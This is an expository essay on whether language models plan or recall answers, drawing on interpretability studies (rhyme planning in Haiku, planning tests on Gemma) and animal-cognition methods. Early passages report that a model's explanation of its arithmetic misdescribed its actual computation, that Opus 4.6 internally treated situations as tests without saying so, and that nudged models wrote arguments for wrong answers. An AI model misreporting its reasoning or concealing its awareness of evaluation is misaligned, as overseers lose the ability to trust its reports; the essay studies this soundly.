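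A model's account of its own method can be wrong even on simple tasks. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied the computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. They found that when Haiku added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated that the sum was near 92 while another determined that it ended in 5. When asked how it had got 95, Haiku described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

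Traces can leave things out as well. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a system to translate the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.6 into sentences. Some of these sentences indicated that the model was treating its situation as a test when its written output did not mention this. Nobody can check such a belief directly, but signs of it were more common in tests than in ordinary use, and less common when the researchers made the tests more realistic. A model could likewise recognize the spoon test without mentioning Tulving.

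Sometimes a model has an answer first and writes the reasoning afterwards. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which models nudged towards a wrong answer then wrote arguments for it. The paper treats this as a form of planning, since the model already has an answer and writes towards it. A reader's comment on *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's post about the Haiku study, makes the same connection. But this is planning what to write, which a model can do without planning how to do the task. A model that has recalled the answer "spoon" could still plan a persuasive paragraph that ends with that word.

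### A rhyme chosen before the line

The best-known internal evidence of planning comes from a poetry experiment in the same Haiku study. Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model could have written the second line word by word and looked for a rhyme only at the end, or chosen "rabbit" first and written a line to lead up to it.

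A network's activity at each token is a long list of numbers called *activations*. The researchers trained a second network that breaks these down into *features*, each of which tends to respond to one recognizable thing, such as a particular word. At the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line, features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active. The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like", several words before the rhyme.

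The researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, and Haiku wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", changing the middle of the line as well as the end. They also steered Haiku towards a new end word, either "rabbit" or "green", in a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with that word in 70 per cent of cases. One poem began "The silver moon casts its gentle light". Its second line had been about a peaceful night, but when they steered Haiku towards "green", it became "Upon the meadow's verdant green." In the carrot couplet, steering Haiku towards "green" worked only at the line break.

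Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later found signs of the same plan in Opus 4.6, a much larger model. They edited the sentences that described the model's activity, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and converted the difference back into activations. Opus 4.6 then wrote "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The edit worked about half the time, and some of the other lines were odd.

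A stored couplet cannot explain these results, because reciting one would not produce a sensible new line for a word the experimenter had planted. Haiku's earlier words depended on a later one. This still falls short of online planning, because the study does not show that Haiku compared the lines its two candidate words would lead to.

The evidence also has gaps. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because Haiku does not always plan or because their method missed some features. Across all kinds of prompts, the method gave them a satisfying explanation about a quarter of the time, and they published the successes. The features' labels are the researchers' interpretations, based on the texts in which each feature is most active. The interventions are more convincing than the labels because readers can see for themselves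 that the line changed.

### Two tests for planning ahead

To look for planning in many answers, researchers need fixed criteria. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, proposed two tests and applied them to Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. The procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. Pick a point in the model's answer and find the features that drive the next token. This usually leaves 20,000 to 30,000 of several million candidates.
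2. Keep the features that promote a token the model writes only later. This is the first test, *future-token encoding*.
3. Suppress those features at the earlier point and let the model write the rest again. The second test, *precursor influence*, requires three changes: the next token is different, at least one token on the way to the later one is different, and the later token no longer appears.
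4. If the features pass both tests, count the case as planning. If suppressing them matters only just before the later token, count it as improvisation.

The researchers leave a case undecided if the later token was already in the prompt, because the model may simply have been attending to it there. They do the same if the suppression turns the output into nonsense.

In one programming task, the model had to sort a list of subjects and marks by the mark, the second item in each pair. Python counts from zero, so the program needs a "1" to refer to that item. When the model was about to write a comma after the name of the list, a feature was already promoting the "1", which came eight tokens later. With that feature suppressed, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma and never wrote the "1", so the program failed.

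Nainani and colleagues applied the tests to 60 programming tasks that the model could solve. They classified 13 as planning, 11 as improvisation, and the other 36 as neither. An earlier version of the model, not yet trained to follow instructions, solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. It often planned on the planning tasks too, but sometimes for the wrong token. In one case it was preparing both a right and a wrong formula, and suppressing the wrong one made it produce the right one.

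On the carrot couplet, Gemma-2-2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No group of features passed both tests, and the features for "habit" mattered only at the last word, so the case counted as improvisation. Haiku and Gemma both produced an acceptable rhyme, and a reader could not have told from the two lines that only Haiku had planned its rhyme.

These tests distinguish planning from improvisation, but not from recall. One of the 13 planning cases was a program for the formula n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6, in which the model was preparing the "2" before it opened the first bracket. A model that had memorized the formula would probably do that too, just as a person reciting a poem knows how the line ends. Suppressing the "2" would then disrupt the recitation, so the case would pass the second test as well. This is a serious worry because the tasks came from MBPP, and every MBPP item had a duplicate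 in Olmo 3's training data. Gemma's training data are different, but the problems are common, so it may have seen them too. Planting a new goal, as with "green", gives better evidence against recall because the model has to find a new way to reach it.

### Information that a model holds but does not use

Predicting a model's later words from its earlier activations is not enough to show that it planned them, though some studies claim to find planning on this basis alone. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) explain in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that a model writing 0, 2, 4, 6 does not need to plan the later numbers, even though a program can probably predict them from the model's activations. They require evidence that an internal representation causes the later word and also causes the model to write words that lead up to it.

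In the paper's simplest example, the model should continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an" because the next word will be "accountant". The two smallest models always wrote "a". The largest, Qwen-3 14B, chose "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that needed it, and suppressing its features for the planned word made "an" less likely. This plan reaches one word ahead. In rhyming couplets, Qwen-3 models often identified a rhyme early but seldom shaped the line to suit it.

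In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) clearly show that a model can hold information without using it. They trained a simple classifier to predict the rhyme from a model's activations at the line break, and it worked well for the largest Qwen3, Llama-3 and Gemma-3 models. They then replaced those activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme in up to 63 per cent of attempts. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never did, because they were still relying on the last word of the first line.

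Maar and colleagues reached a conclusion more favorable to planning. They tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion weights and found that changing the activations at either the last word or the line break changed both the rhyme and the words before it. They also took second lines that the models had written, removed the first line and the final word of the second, and had the model supply the missing word. In every model, the new word belonged to the original rhyme family more often than chance, so the earlier words had evidently led up to the rhyme.

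The studies disagree less than they seem to. Maar and colleagues looked for preparation for a sound such as "-ight", while Nainani and colleagues looked for a particular word. A model can prepare for a rhyme without having chosen the word. Changing the activations at the last word of the first line may also have much the same effect as changing that word in the prompt, so it is weaker evidence of a plan than changing them at the line break.

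The timing of the measurement may matter too. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, suggest that a model's first plan is often unreliable because a prompt written by a person differs from the text the model would write. As the model produces more of its own text, the plan shifts and then settles.

In one experiment, researchers had two models with 7 and 8 billion weights list 60 guesses at the heights of random British adults, and tried to predict each guess from the model's activations eight tokens earlier. Predictions were poor at first but became very accurate later in the list. In a second experiment, the models saw 64 numbers drawn at random around a fixed average and had to continue the series. When that average was 10, the first number the 8-billion-weight model added averaged about −2. It averaged about 9 when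 the model continued from 64 numbers it had generated itself.

If this account is right, a researcher who finds no plan at the start of an answer should check again later in the answer. But Hanna and Ameisen's objection applies to the height experiment. The models always wrote their most likely next token, so they may have produced repetitive patterns, which would make later guesses predictable without any plan. The researchers also did not test whether changing the activations changed the guesses.

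A model can also fail because it doesn't use information it has. Huang and colleagues trained a classifier to judge from a model's activations whether a proposed answer was correct. In 32 per cent of cases, the classifier was right and the model's own judgement was wrong. A wrong answer therefore doesn't show that the model lacked the information it needed.

### How renamed actions acquire a meaning

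Kharlapenko and colleagues looked inside a model, QwQ-32B, while it solved planning problems, which are very different from rhymes and articles. The model solved 96 per cent of their plain four-block problems. With misleading names, its accuracy ranged from 5 to 47 per cent, depending on the words. It did worst when the words suggested a story of their own, such as planting and harvesting, and better when they were unrelated.

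The researchers recorded the model's activations for each renamed action throughout each solution trace. Early in a trace, the activations for "attack" had little in common with those for the words that meant "pick up" under other sets of names. They became more alike until about 7,000 tokens in, when the model typically stopped examining single actions and began to chain them together. By then the model represented the actions partly by what they did in the problem.

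To test whether this mattered, the researchers took the later activations from problems the model had solved and added them early in its work on other problems. Accuracy rose by up to 10 percentage points for some names, but by much less on average. Activations averaged over many sets of names helped more than those from a single set, which suggests that the useful part was the action's role rather than the word. Even random noise helped a little in the early layers, perhaps because it weakened the misleading meanings.

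This is good evidence that QwQ-32B worked out what the actions meant during the task, which a stored answer would not require. It is less clear what the model did with those meanings, because the activations also came to resemble those from plain Blocksworld problems. The model may have translated the new words into a familiar domain and then applied a routine it already had. Kharlapenko and colleagues think it didn't, because it never mentioned Blocksworld except when the names were random strings, but a model can recognize a domain without mentioning it in its trace. The base model from which QwQ-32B was made showed nearly the same change in meaning when it read QwQ's traces, so the change isn't special to reasoning models.

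### A second route to the inference

Haiku must have been trained on a great many rhyming couplets, so it is far from what animal psychologists would call a naive subject. Researchers could still find evidence that it planned its lines. When they changed its representation of the word a line would end on, it wrote a different line leading to the new word. Success on a new task is evidence of planning because the subject has no stored answer to use, but an intervention can provide evidence even on a familiar task, by showing that what the subject represents about the future affects what it does now.

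So far, the plans in these experiments reach only one word to about a line of verse or code ahead, while the sliding puzzles took up to 60 moves. Most of the models are also small, with Opus 4.6 the main exception, and the results vary so much between models that a finding about one may not hold for another.

The same method could in principle test a longer chain of reasoning. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the phrase "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model activated features for Texas as an intermediate step before answering "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

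In the dial version of the spoon test, the corresponding step is predicting that the dial will be at the leaf tomorrow. If the experimenter changed "leaf" to "moon" inside the model, a model that works from the dial's position should switch from the vink to the dorrel, while one that had stored "vink" should not. A model that only counts marks would also switch, so this result wouldn't show that a model compares the tools. To show that, the experimenter would have to find the model's predictions for the tools it rejects and show that changing one of them can change its choice. None of these studies has done that inside a model solving a planning problem.

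## Does the reasoning behind animal planning tests still hold for models that have read about them?

Animal psychologists credit an ape or a crow with planning when they have eliminated the other explanations for its choice. A language model adds an explanation that no ape does, because it may have read about the test. There are four main answers to what follows from this:

1. The argument fails for language models. Nobody can list everything a model has read, so nobody can ever rule out recall.
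2. The argument holds if the test is new in the respects that matter. The model may have read about the test, as long as the known kinds of recall would make it fail.
3. Complete newness is the wrong demand. Human adults have also read books and gone to school, and using a remembered method on a new problem may itself be planning.
4. Behaviour is the wrong evidence. Researchers should look at what happens inside the model.

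### Can anyone ever rule out recall?

The case for giving up on the argument rests largely on Kambhampati's idea of approximate retrieval, that a model can piece together an answer from similar questions and answers. If he is right, even a complete search of the training data that found no spoon test would not rule out recall. The idea fit the evidence well when models failed nearly every disguised Blocksworld problem. According to Corrêa and colleagues, the common view then was that language models were sophisticated pattern matchers that couldn't reason through a problem with many steps, and so couldn't plan. They think recent models have overturned the conclusion that language models can't plan.

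The argument is also weak in assuming that you have to know what a model has read before you can rule out recall. In the dial version of the spoon test, the facts change from trial to trial, so the score alone can rule out a stored answer.

If tests were valid only when the subject's full history was known, most animal studies would fail too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* describes a more workable standard from the philosopher Julian Reiss, in which the support for a hypothesis depends on how many alternatives researchers have eliminated and how plausible those alternatives were.

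A sceptic can reply that a model that solves the dial problem pieced together a method from similar puzzles, and that may well be true. But if approximate retrieval covers methods as well as answers, it is hard to name a result that would count against it. Animal psychologists have met the same difficulty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics of the claim that chimpanzees understand what others see or want can explain each experiment by a learned rule about behaviour, but they tend to add the rule after the result is known. The sceptic's explanation is testable only if the sceptic states in advance which problems the model will fail.

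The sceptic is still right about Tulving's story in its published form, where recall and planning both predict "spoon".

### Problems that nobody had solved

In 2026, AI models proved mathematical results that had been open problems. The models may have relied on published techniques, as mathematicians do, but no text contained the proofs, so the models can't have recalled them. This counts against any version of approximate retrieval that limits models to answers somebody has already written down.

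A model's ability to prove new theorems does not show how it answers a particular planning test. A mathematician who proves new theorems still remembers that 7 × 8 is 56 instead of working it out, and a model that can prove a theorem may still answer "spoon" because it has read Tulving. A finished proof also doesn't show how the model found it. The model may have worked out where several strategies would lead, or it may have written one attempt after another until one passed a check.

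The proofs do affect how confident you can reasonably be, before a test, that a model plans. If a pass is 18 times as likely from a model that plans as from one that doesn't, a pass raises your confidence from 50 per cent to 95, but from 1 per cent only to 15. Starting at 1 per cent is hard to defend if your reason was that models can only repeat what they have read.

### New in the respects that matter

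Newness can be judged relative to each known rival explanation, by asking whether that explanation predicts failure on the test. In the crow experiment, for instance, a bird with a fixed favourite tool would have failed at least half the trials. In 1990, the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson argued that to identify the mental states behind an action, you have to know what the animal would have done if its circumstances had differed in specified ways. A new problem helps show this because it changes those circumstances.

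*Position*, by Rane and colleagues, describes how much work it can take to rule out other ways of passing a test. Elizabeth Brannon and Herbert Terrace wanted to know whether macaques could judge the number of items in a picture. If all the items are the same size, more items cover more of the picture, so a monkey could succeed by judging the area. If the total area stays the same, the items get smaller as their number grows, so the monkey could judge their size instead. Brannon and Terrace ended up with seven sets of pictures, each designed to block a different way of succeeding without judging number.

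The number of problems can also matter. Pigeons that had to match pictures memorized the right responses when there were 24 pictures, but switched to a general rule when the same task used more, up to 768. A model might likewise recall answers on a small published set of problems and plan on a large new one, so it may be a mistake to ask whether it plans or recalls in general.

The obvious weakness of relative newness is that an experimenter can only block the rivals somebody has thought of. Suppose you start with a 50 per cent probability for planning, 40 per cent for the known rivals and 10 per cent for something nobody has imagined. A planner passes 90 per cent of the time, the known rivals 5 per cent, and the unknown rival as often as the planner. A pass raises planning to 80 per cent and cuts the known rivals to 4, but the unknown rival rises to 16. However many times the model passes,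 your confidence in planning can't go above

> P(planning) / (P(planning) + P(unknown rival)) = 0.5 / 0.6 = 83 per cent

Adding a very different test can raise this limit in a way that more trials of the same kind can't, because the unknown rival explanation would then have to account for success on both tests. The dial problem and a 4-by-4 sliding puzzle with blocked cells have little in common except that a planner could solve them, so passing both is better evidence of planning than passing the dial test twice as often.

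The figures are invented, and the 10 per cent assigned to the unknown may be too low or too high. A sceptic could always choose a larger number. But this is an ordinary disagreement about evidence, and animal psychologists have it too.

### People have also been taught

We would still say that an adult who packs a spoon for a party has planned, even if her mother once told her to think ahead. If prior teaching ruled out planning, hardly any adult could pass a planning test. It seems unfair to apply that standard to models when we don't apply it to people.

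Using a remembered method can also be planning. Whether it is depends on the method, not on where it came from. Suppose two students learn from a book how to solve dial problems. One learns to compare where the tools would leave the dial, and the other learns to count marks. Both remember a method that works on new problems, but only the first student is planning.

A model that learned from thousands of textbooks how to compare consequences would still be planning when it compared them. This is the best reason not to require complete novelty. But a test with new problems isn't enough, because a model could also get the right answer without comparing consequences.

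### The Tower of London on a second attempt

Psychologists worry about prior experience when they test people. They use the Tower of London, a puzzle with coloured balls on three pegs, to measure *executive functions*, the abilities people need when an established routine is not enough. Tyburski, Kerestey and colleagues (2021) explain in *Assessment of Motor Planning and Inhibition Performance in Non-Clinical Sample* that such a test is supposed to measure how someone copes with new problems, but the problems are no longer new when the person takes it again. This suggests that the test measures planning best on first use. Tyburski and colleagues also excluded anyone with an education in psychology, presumably because such people might already know the tests.

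Repeating the test changes how people do it, though less than this argument might suggest. In *A novel index to measure pre‐planning in the Tower of London task*, Schumacher, Rahm and colleagues (2025) analysed the times of 179 young adults who took the test twice within a week. The second time, some had identical problems and others had the same problems with the ball colours swapped. Their average thinking time before the first move fell from 14.2 to 12.3 seconds, and the time they took to make the moves fell from 8.7 to 7.0 seconds. They also solved about 1.5 more of the 24 problems, with no significantly smaller improvement among those who had swapped colours.

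The second time, people's thinking time fell by 14 per cent and their moving time by 20 per cent, so the share of time they spent thinking first stayed at about 61 per cent. If they had replaced planning with a remembered solution, we would expect thinking time to fall more than moving time. Those who solved more problems the second time also tended to increase the share of time they spent thinking first. Thinking time is an indirect measure of planning, since someone may spend it trying to remember, but there is no sign that people stopped planning after one session.

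Changing the problems doesn't remove the effects of practice. Tyburski and colleagues tested 20 people on a harder five-disc version, then again eight weeks later with different problems of the same difficulty. The time before the first move fell sharply, but the number of unnecessary moves and the time spent moving did not change significantly. *Reliability and validity of neurobehavioral function on the Psychology Experimental Building Language* likewise found that people retaking the test used about as many moves as before but solved the problems faster.

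Practice does not affect every mental test, either. *A comprehensive psychometrics of cognitive ability measures* found no significant practice effect for 14 of 24 measures of abilities such as attention and memory.

The human studies involve one earlier session, whereas a model may have trained on thousands of puzzles. A closer comparison would be a person who had practised the Tower of London every day for years. She might still plan on hard problems, but you would want more evidence of planning than her score.

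Psychologists trust the Tower of London partly because its results fit other facts about human planning. Schumacher and colleagues compared 60 people who had had a stroke with healthy people of similar age, sex and education. The stroke patients spent less time thinking before they moved (10.1 seconds against 12.1) and solved fewer of the problems in the fewest possible moves (49 per cent against 58). Nobody has comparable evidence linking a language model's score to a separate measure of whether it plans. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* argues more generally that a test that measures an ability well in people can measure it poorly in AI systems, which can memorize far more and may find shortcuts that people would not.

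So the comparison with people justifies letting a model use what it has learned, but it doesn't justify interpreting the model's score in the same way as a person's.

### Is pretraining more like evolution, experience or school?

How much prior knowledge an experimenter should allow depends partly on what kind of process pretraining resembles:

| Comparison | What fits | What does not fit | What to control for |
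|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution | It happens before the model takes any test and leaves lasting tendencies | Evolution does not give an animal a written answer to an experiment | Tendencies that happen to favour the right answer |
| Learning from experience | Each wrong prediction changes the weights a little | The model predicts text and does not act and meet the consequences | Earlier success with the same choice or procedure |
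| Schooling | It passes on what other people have found out | Nobody designed the whole course or kept a full record of it | What the model may have read about the test and its solution |

A jay's inherited tendency to store food doesn't invalidate a planning test, but an experimenter still has to check that the tendency doesn't explain the result. Language models acquire comparable tendencies in training, so tests of models need the same check. Mitchell's essay describes research in which GPT-4 made more errors when the correct answer was an unlikely piece of text than when an equivalent task had a likelier one. She compares this to biases that people may retain from early human evolution. In a spoon test, the wrong objects should therefore be about as common in ordinary text as the right one.

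Post-training, in which developers reward a model for correct solutions, is more like learning from experience. It raises the same problem as the ravens' bottle caps, because the model may repeat what earned rewards before instead of planning. If a model has already earned rewards on packing problems, the experimenter needs a problem in which the choice or procedure that earned them would fail.

A model that has read about Tulving is most like a student who learned something at school, because it got the useful information from other people's reports. Animals can learn from others in a similar way. In the early twentieth century, blue tits learned to open milk bottles, partly by watching birds that already could. To test whether a blue tit can work this out alone, you would need one from a place where no bird opens bottles. The nearest equivalent for language models is a model trained only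 on old text, and such models are still too weak for most planning tests.

School can also build an ability, so it would be odd to discount everything a pupil learned there when deciding whether she can plan. *Executive functions form a single construct and are associated with schooling* reports this association in three low- and middle-income countries. It doesn't show that school improves planning, since children who plan well may also stay in school longer. Captive apes are a clearer example of how an unusual upbringing can build abilities. They learn to point, use sign language and solve problems with tools in ways that wild apes do not. An experimenter studying what apes can do has no reason to ignore these abilities just because people helped produce them.

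All three comparisons fit some part of a model's training, which makes the controls difficult. Researchers can raise a chick by hand to see which behaviour appears without teaching, but a model's general tendencies, practised routines and facts from books are all stored in the same weights. An experimenter therefore has to control for all three, but only where they could produce the right answer without planning.

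Chimpanzees share a fairly recent ancestor with us, which gives some reason to think that similar behaviour has a similar cause. Language models have no such ancestor, but this doesn't settle whether they plan, since distantly related species can evolve the same ability separately. Scrub jays and cuttlefish both seem to remember what they ate or stored, where and when, although their lines split more than 550 million years ago.

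### Should evidence from inside the model replace behaviour?

If recall, a routine and planning can all produce the same answer, one could argue for no longer collecting answers. The couplet study is the strongest argument for stopping, because it found evidence of a planned rhyme even though Haiku was not a naive subject.

Researchers can't recognize planning inside a network without knowing how planning affects behaviour. To find the model's prediction that the dial will be at the leaf, they have to see which activity appears when the dial will be there, then check that changing that activity changes the model's choice. Both steps use behaviour. Outside researchers also usually can't examine the weights of the best commercial models, so a rule that only internal evidence counts would leave most questions about those models to the companies that sell them.

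Behaviour can also provide evidence about mechanism that a pass mark doesn't record. In what the comparative psychologist Alex Taylor and his colleagues call *signature testing*, the experimenter looks for the pattern of errors, limits and biases that a particular process would produce, as well as whether the animal succeeds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they propose this because too many different processes can explain a success. For the dial problem, an experimenter could make a wrong tool's result harder to work out, by giving it a longer chain of rules, while leaving the right tool easy. A model that compares the tools should then take longer or make more mistakes, but one that counts marks and names the matching tool should not.

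At present, neither behavioural nor internal evidence is enough on its own to show whether a model plans. Researchers can use behavioural tests to rule out some explanations, then examine the model's internals to distinguish between those that remain.

Until then, researchers could borrow a cautious term from animal psychology. Adult meerkats bring injured prey to their young, and do this less as the pups grow up. This looks like teaching, but nobody knows whether the adults represent what a pup knows, so researchers call it "functional" teaching. The term describes what the behaviour achieves without specifying what produces it. Rane and colleagues recommend the same practice for language models, many of which already plan in this functional sense.

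### What a failure means

Scientists once concluded that gibbons couldn't use tools because the animals would not pick one up from the ground to get food. But gibbons live in trees, and their hands are poorly suited to picking things up from a flat surface. When experimenters hung the tools from a branch, the gibbons used them easily. An essay in the magazine Asterisk describes this case and another in which elephants failed to recognize themselves in mirrors that were too small. It compares both with early language models such as GPT-3, which often failed math word problems until someone added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt.

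Psychologists distinguish between *competence*, having an ability, and *performance*, showing it on a particular test. Mitchell gives an example from her group's work on coloured-grid puzzles. When given the puzzles as images, models sometimes stated the right rule but produced the wrong grid because they had misjudged its size. Anyone who marked only the grids would have concluded that the models did not understand the rule.

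The same arithmetic applies to failures as to passes. Suppose you start out 50 per cent confident that a subject can plan, and a subject that can't plan would fail the test 95 per cent of the time. If a planner would fail only 10 per cent of the time, one failure lowers your confidence to about 10 per cent. If the format is so awkward that a planner would fail 60 per cent of the time, one failure lowers it only to about 39 per cent. New variants often use strange words and unfamiliar layouts, which can make a failure less convincing even though they make a pass more convincing.

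Blaming a test's format for a negative result can become an excuse. Researchers who believe that chimpanzees understand other minds have sometimes blamed negative results on poor experimental design, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it is then unclear whether to reject the hypothesis or revise it. The gibbon researchers had evidence that the format was the problem, because the animals succeeded when they changed it. Someone who blames the format of a dial test should also try changing it, for example by replacing the invented words with ordinary ones while still drawing the facts at random.

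The new format must not make planning unnecessary. The prompt can tell the model to think step by step, which gives it space to reason. It should not include an instruction such as "first find where the dial will be tomorrow, then count the marks to the lock", because the model could follow that routine without planning.

How much evidence to require also depends on the consequences of being wrong. Writing about animal welfare, the philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that researchers should consider what would happen to the animals if they wrongly denied, or wrongly accepted, that a species has a certain mental state. A researcher who wants to understand a model and an official who has to decide whether it is safe could therefore reasonably set different standards for the same test.

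### What the three guides recommend

Rane and colleagues, Voudouris and colleagues, and Mitchell all want AI researchers to learn from animal psychology. They agree that a high score means little until somebody has tested other explanations for it, and that a test must suit the subject being tested. They differ in emphasis, and their advice conflicts on one point.

Voudouris and colleagues give equal weight to overestimating and underestimating a model's abilities. As an example of overestimating, they describe image-recognition systems that identify objects as well as people do but fail when someone changes the picture in ways a person can't see. Unlike them, Mitchell discusses what a model may have read about a test. She also goes furthest in asking researchers to investigate how a model reaches its answers. She wants them to repeat each other's experiments and publish negative results,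 though AI conferences tend to regard such work as unoriginal.

Rane and colleagues favour tests that depend less on language, so that fluent writing can't pass for understanding. They also say that a test should never put its subject at a disadvantage. These two recommendations can conflict. When GPT-4o fell to chance on their animal-style version of transitive inference, they concluded that it lacked a general ability. But Voudouris and colleagues' warning about unsuitable tests applies here, since GPT-4o handles language best. A further experiment could keep the trial-by-trial format but tell the model that the words have an order. This would help show whether GPT-4o lacks the ability or the test was unsuitable.

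The conflict concerns Morgan's Canon, a rule from early animal psychology that says not to explain an action by a higher mental ability if a lower one will do. Rane and colleagues recommend it as a guard against reading too much into behaviour. Voudouris and colleagues also want to guard against reading too little into it, which is hard to combine with a general preference for the lower explanation. Many philosophers also reject the rule, because it is often unclear which explanation is lower and why the simpler one should be more likely to be true.

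The ranking is especially unclear for language models, because storing a huge number of texts and finding the relevant one may not be simpler than comparing four objects. Recall is still a serious rival explanation, because researchers have caught models doing it, as with the altered riddles. Experimenters therefore have good reason to test for recall whenever a published answer exists, but not to favor it as an explanation on a problem where it predicts the wrong answer.
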